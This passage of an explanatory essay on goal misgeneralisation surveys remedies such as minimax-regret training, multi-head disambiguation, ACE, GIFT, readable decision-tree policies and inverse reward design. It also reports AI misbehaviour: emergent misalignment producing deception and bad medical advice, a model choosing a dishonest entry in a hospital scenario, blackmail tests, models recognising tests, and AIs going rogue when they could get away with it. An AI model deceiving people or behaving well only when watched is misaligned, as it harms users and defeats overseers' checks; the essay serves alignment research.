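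By contrast, researchers such as Beren Millidge hold that values generalise well because models learn human concepts in pretraining. On this view, a pretrained model already has a concept of kindness, with all its exceptions and hard cases, so developers can direct the model towards it with a modest amount of fine-tuning instead of building the concept from examples. The advice experiment fits this view, since it used 3 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, and the effect carried over to quite different situations.

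Emergent misalignment is also evidence for this view. Insecure code, lies about history and bad medical advice have little in common except that people disapprove of them. A model that is trained to write insecure code and then starts doing the other two must have some broad concept of bad conduct that resembles ours. If training can make a model behave worse in general, it should also be able to make it behave better in general.

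But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't depend on the machine misunderstanding human values. In the hospital scenario, OLMo-3 knew which entry was honest, but that knowledge didn't determine which one it chose. The fact that a concept is broad also doesn't guarantee that training will select it, because models can also learn to behave well in one context and badly in another.

The experiments can't show which side is right, mostly because they test the wrong kinds of novelty. They break correlations or change background features, whereas the worry about new options is partly about new dimensions and ontology shifts. Dimensions that are new to a language model are hard to find, because somebody has usually written about them. One possible test would be to train a model only on text from before the invention of aircraft, explain flight to it, and compare its view of how far up a landowner's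 property extends with what courts later decided.

Some new options also differ from old ones in a way that developers can't safely vary. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI could succeed at going rogue. His plan starts by ensuring that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and this good behaviour then has to extend to the dangerous ones. "I could not get away with this" is true in every safe case, so it is a background feature of the training. The usual remedy for a background feature is to add a few examples where it is false, but here that would give an untested AI a real chance to do harm.

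Developers can use simulations instead, as in the blackmail tests, but these work only if the AI believes they are real. OpenAI warns that training on documents about alignment might make models better at recognising tests without making them better aligned. Kutasov and colleagues say that a rate of 0% on their tests doesn't rule out situations in which the model would take harmful actions on its own. They also say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods will work on more capable models.

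One can therefore be optimistic about present models and worried about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future systems. Given a choice between what Claude 3 Opus would want on ideal reflection and what an average person would want, evhub slightly prefers Claude, though considers the choice close.

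## Detecting an ambiguous concept and deciding how to act

Developers can't safely give an untested AI a real chance to go rogue, but they can vary many other features of its training. For example, moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels was enough to change what the agents learned. The main difficulty is knowing which features to vary.

### Varying the features that went together

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers a learner that gets data from several environments and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. A parameter γ measures how differently the environments disturb the spurious correlations, which hold in training but fail later. If γ is zero, the right features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data, just as more photographs of wolves on snow can't show whether the label depends on the wolf or the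 snow. A few diverse environments can therefore help more than many similar ones. Even when the data determine the right features, a practical method may not find them. On artificial problems, an exhaustive search needed far fewer examples than the best fast method did.

Training a model on examples that break some spurious correlations can help it handle others. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that take images and text, then tested them on types of spurious correlation they had not been fine-tuned on. The more types the models had trained on, the better they did on the unseen ones. But their accuracy on ordinary examples fell, perhaps because a cue such as snow is usually right, so a model that stops using it loses useful information.

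A similar approach works for language models that learn from people's preferences between answers. A *tie* is a pair of answers that are equally good. Training on a tie between a long answer and a short one makes a model less likely to favour length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) estimates how much each tie would reduce a model's reliance on spurious features, then trains only on the most useful ties. When the experimenters reversed the spurious correlations, models trained this way were more accurate than models trained on a larger set of randomly chosen ties. The method assumes that developers already have a pool of reliable ties. To create a tie that concerns length, someone has to think of length and decide that it doesn't matter.

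### Training against the worst levels

An automatic search can find some variations that people miss. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek and colleagues first show why rare exceptions often fail to correct an agent. They call a game level *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can earn less than the best possible reward on that level by more than some amount C.

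Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always follows the proxy then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training doesn't find the exact optimum. If it can stop anywhere within 0.02 of the optimum, it may well stop at this agent. Suppose also that 95% of levels after training are distinguishing and C is 0.5. The agent's average loss after training can then exceed 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. Their first theorem generalises this example. If the share of distinguishing levels is no greater than the error allowed in training, maximising average reward can produce a misgeneralising agent.

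*Minimax-regret* training replaces the fixed mix of levels with an adversary, a program that picks the levels where the agent's regret is greatest. The agent trains to make this greatest regret as small as possible. The 99% of levels where the proxy works no longer dilute the failures, because the adversary can pick the other 1% every time. By the second theorem, an agent within ε of the minimax optimum has a regret of at most ε under any mix of the available levels. This is because the agent can observe which level it is in, so some policy has no regret on any level, which makes the optimum zero.

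Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests. One adversary stored the levels with the highest regret and replayed them, and another also made small edits to the stored levels. Both estimated regret using either the agent's best score so far on a level or an exact solution that a separate program computed.

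Agents trained on ordinary random levels learned the right goal only when about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, or about 1% in the dish game. In the corner game, every version of the adversary succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. The editing adversary that used exact solutions did well in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

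Exact solutions are seldom available outside small games. In Keys and Chests, the editing adversary produced worse results than random levels when it relied on past scores. Agents rarely score highly by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary's estimate of how much better they could have done in those levels was probably too low.

The guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can choose. When there were initially no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if the edits could create some. If the program that generates kitchens has no setting for carbon monoxide, the adversary can't choose a kitchen that contains it. Minimax-regret training also needs the right reward in the unusual levels it finds, so someone must already have decided what the agent should do there.

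### Learning several concepts at once

Developers sometimes have examples of the new conditions but no labels for them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use such examples to find more than one concept that fits the training data:

1. Build a network with a shared body and two or more *heads*, each of which gives its own label.
2. Train every head to label the training pictures correctly.
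3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent labels to the unlabelled pictures.
4. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The third step minimises *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's answer helps to predict another's. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show wolves and foxes on snow and on grass, with equal numbers of all four combinations. If both heads classify by the animal, they always agree, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If one classifies by the animal and the other by the ground, they agree on half the pictures, and their mutual information is 0 bits. Training the heads simply to disagree would work less well, because they can give opposite answers while using the same feature.

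In one test, the researchers removed the exceptions from a set of bird pictures, so that every waterbird in training had water behind it and every landbird had land. Their method classified 82.4% of pictures correctly on the combination of bird and background where it did worst, compared with 34.8% for two ordinary networks. It did better with four labels from the new conditions than two rival methods did with 128.

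The method is not always more accurate than the alternatives. On a set of celebrity photographs with an imperfect correlation, its accuracy in its worst group was 55%, compared with 81% for another method. But the other method needed labels for the spurious feature to choose its settings, and without them its accuracy was only 41%.

Aligned AI, a company where Armstrong works, developed its *Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation* (ACE) for the same purpose. It also published *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, which describes a test using the faces marked "happy" or "sad". An algorithm has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, and the benchmark scores both on all four combinations of expression and word. A person can then say how to classify a smiling face marked "sad".

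*CoinRun* reports a test of ACE on a game-playing agent. After the usual CoinRun training, the agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. ACE compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to getting the coin and the other to reaching the end of the level. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another version, a person would look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the right one, and the agent would train on its own estimate of that reward.

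| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right runs into the coin more than half the time, so the most informative figures are the differences from the first row. Ordinary training added less than 4 percentage points, while ACE with one answer added about 16, a large improvement for one bit of information. But this agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, so the paper's subtitle, *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is too strong. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

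Averaging the rewards helped because an agent can collect the coin and then go on to the end. It would not help with directly opposed goals, as in Filan's bank-balance example.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023; "OOD" means "out of distribution") examined methods of this type and found them highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data. Changing the learning algorithm could also change which concepts were learned. Looking for more than two concepts brought no meaningful improvement.

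If only 10% of the unlabelled pictures break the correlation between animal and ground, a head that goes by the animal and one that goes by the ground will agree on the other 90%. Their mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, so the training penalises the pair of heads that the developers want. It might even push one head into mislabelling ordinary pictures. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) also learn a set of concepts when the correlation in training is complete, but they train for disagreement on only some of the new inputs.

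All these methods need unlabelled data that contain the relevant new feature. If the new pictures all show daytime scenes, the heads are not trained to differ on night scenes. Two heads can also learn at most two of the 64 concepts that fit the wolf classifier's training data, and the right one may not be among them.

### Inferring what the person was trying to do

A language model's knowledge of human aims can help select a concept without any new labels. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026), in *GIFT*, apply this to a robot arm that learns from demonstrations. Suppose someone shows the robot how to put a paintbrush in a bag. The robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on the table. GIFT works as follows:

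1. The robot learns a reward function from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning.
2. A language model compares the demonstrations with movements that the person did not prefer, and describes the difference as an aim, such as "pack art supplies".
3. For each new object, the language model judges whether it plays the same role under that aim as some object from training. If it does, the robot treats it as that object. Otherwise, the robot treats it as a distraction.
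4. The robot scores its possible movements with the old reward function, without any retraining.

Under this aim, the clay counts as a paintbrush, but the toothbrush and scrubber don't. Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects. GIFT had to predict which of two movements the person would prefer. It beat the next best method by 20% on the two more complex tasks, packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on the other two.

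Methods that compared appearances tended to confuse a broomstick with a paintbrush, and methods that compared names tended to confuse a toothbrush with a paintbrush. Another method used the same language model without the inferred aim, and it often classified relevant objects as irrelevant. The improvement therefore came partly from the inferred aim, not just from the language model's general knowledge.

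The aim itself can be ambiguous. A paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "set aside painting supplies", but modelling clay fits only the first. GIFT replaces ambiguity about objects with ambiguity about aims, which a language model can usually guess better than a robot can, though it can still be wrong. Amin and colleagues note that language models vary unpredictably in how abstractly they describe an aim, and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain.

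They also prove that if the reward changes smoothly with dissimilarity, the error from treating a new situation as an old one can't exceed a constant times the dissimilarity. But this dissimilarity is relative to the inferred aim, so the bound gives little protection if that aim is wrong.

Objects with features that were absent from the demonstrations cause a further problem. A craft knife is an art supply, so GIFT would probably give it the same value as a paintbrush. If nothing sharp appeared in the demonstrations, the old reward function has no term for sharpness, and the robot might pack the knife with its blade exposed.

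### Reading the learned rule

If people could read an agent's policy, they might notice a shortcut before it did harm. Neural networks are hard to read, so Marton, Grams and colleagues train agents that use a *decision tree* instead (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024). A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, each on one feature, that ends in an action.

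Researchers often train a network and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, but the copy can behave quite differently from the original. Marton and colleagues' method, SYMPOL, trains the tree directly. This is difficult because a small change to a yes-or-no test usually has no effect on the agent's actions, so ordinary training gives no signal about which way to adjust the test. SYMPOL uses the yes-or-no tests when the agent acts, but calculates the adjustments as if the answers weren't rounded to yes or no. After pruning, its trees had an average of 50.5 nodes, few enough for a person to read.

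In a case study by Marton and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal in the top right corner of a room that contained lava. The goal and the lava never moved, and the agent solved the task consistently. But its decision tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included tests for the goal, and the agent could solve the changed rooms.

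The researchers could see the shortcut in the tree without testing the agent in a changed room, which is an advantage over looking only at scores. But they already knew the goal, and the room was designed to test for this failure as part of a standard set of environments. A tree shows which features an agent uses, but people still have to know which ones it *should* use. They may also fail to notice that the tree has no test for a feature that never varied.

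Readable policies can perform worse than neural networks. On a spacecraft-landing task, SYMPOL's average score was −57, compared with 241 for a neural network, though SYMPOL did better in one of the lava mazes. Marton (2026) writes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models have significant limitations with complex inputs such as images and text, so a 50-node tree could not currently replace a language model.

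For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) first searches the training data for attributes a that change the probability of some label y, so that P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). It then tests causally whether the trained classifier relies on them, since a classifier may ignore many of the correlations in its data. This search is suited to features that varied in training. If every training text is in English, knowing that a text is in English doesn't change the probability of any label, so the search can't flag the language as a shortcut.

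### Planning for the worst reward that fits

An agent that detects an ambiguity still has to decide how to act. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training maps don't contain any.

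The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward function if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w̃ be the weights that Alice gave to the different kinds of terrain and w the weights she really wants. Let φ̃ list how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training when it follows w̃. Then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w),

where β sets how good the robot takes Alice to be at designing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the reward functions she could have written. The training maps have no lava, so the entry for lava in φ̃ is zero whatever she writes. The weight on lava then has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w). If the robot's initial beliefs about the weights were independent, its beliefs about lava stay exactly as they were.

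The robot now has a range of possible rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected reward would ignore that range, because it gives the same plan as using the average weights. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 1, a short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a long route takes eight steps and avoids it. The extra reward for crossing the lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

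| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Long | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one.

In simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava at test time. One registered the lava as grass and the other registered it as the target, and the cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

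In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements that lava affected in an unusual way. The robot still avoided most of the lava when the designer's reward used those measurements directly. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target and so remove the evidence that it was something new.

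Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. If the robot measures every reward relative to the short route, that route always scores 0. The long route scores 6, −4 or, at worst, −14, so the cautious robot takes the short route through the lava. In the researchers' comparison, the best reference point was the average mix of terrain in training, which makes the robot prefer routes like those it took in training.

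Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava, because it is uncertain of the reward for either. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the cautious policy as one that prefers actions whose reward varies little across the possible weights, and would therefore avoid the gold too. Almost every real situation is new in some respect, so a robot that avoided everything of uncertain value would hardly move.

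The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, a robot might describe terrain by its red, green and blue values and consider only rewards that are weighted sums of those values. Probably none of those rewards would rate dirt, grass and lava correctly.

### Acting, asking or abstaining

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that follow-up questions to the designer will be essential. Whether to ask depends on the stakes. Suppose the packing robot meets a new object and has two equally likely readings of its task, one in which the object belongs in the bag and one in which it doesn't. Packing the object is worth +1 in the first case and −3 in the second, and leaving it on the table is worth 0. Asking subtracts 0.2 from the total, and the person always answers correctly.

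- Packing without asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1.
- Leaving the object is worth 0.
- Asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 = 0.3, because the robot packs the object if the answer is yes and leaves it if the answer is no.

Asking is therefore best. More generally, let p be the probability that the object belongs in the bag. Packing is worth 4p − 3 and asking is worth p − 0.2. The robot should leave the object if p is below 0.2, ask if p is between 0.2 and about 0.93, and pack it if p is higher.

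A robot with only one concept effectively has a p of 0 or 1, so it never asks, however easy it is to ask. It needs to generate a second reading before it will ask. Every remedy reaches the same limit at this step, because no method can vary a feature that nobody represents, or list hypotheses about it.

The robot's choice also depends on its rule for handling uncertainty. A robot that maximises its worst-case reward will leave the object, which gives 0, because packing could give −3 and asking gives −0.2 if the answer is no. A robot that minimises its greatest regret will ask. Compared with a robot that knew the right reading, it can lose at most 0.2 by asking, but 1 by leaving the object and 3 by packing it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar weakness in training agents to maximise worst-case reward, which can still produce goal misgeneralisation if some levels offer little reward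 whatever the agent does.

People also make mistakes. If the person's answer is right with probability q and the robot follows it, asking about an object with even odds is worth 2q − 1.7, which is positive only if q is above 0.85. But one answer can settle many cases. If the robot has ten objects of the same kind, a single reliable answer is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 4.8. The ACE agent benefited from this because it applied one answer to every level. A robot that asked about every small detail would use up people's time, and if the penalty for asking about a single object were above 0.5, it would do better to leave the object alone.

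Abstaining isn't always worth 0. The natural comparison is with Marklund and colleagues' baseline, the value of the outcome with no agent. A packing robot that leaves an object on the table comes close to this baseline, but a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a motorway may leave its passengers much worse off than if they had never got in. An agent that always abstains can at best match the baseline, so nobody would have a reason to build it.

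The calculation assumes that there is a right answer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes the same assumption when it describes a designer who implicitly knows the true reward. Marklund and colleagues assume that people could specify their preferences if they had enough time. These assumptions are reasonable for an unstated preference. When people haven't settled a concept, two supervisors may give opposite answers, so the outcome depends on whom the agent asks, and no value of q describes how often the supervisors are right.

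In such a case, an agent could show people where the readings differ and, if waiting is safe, leave the decision to whoever is entitled to make it. Before the *Causby* ruling, a farmer and an airline might each have answered at once if asked who owned the air above a farm. An agent that asked only one of them would have got a clear answer even though the law had not settled the question.
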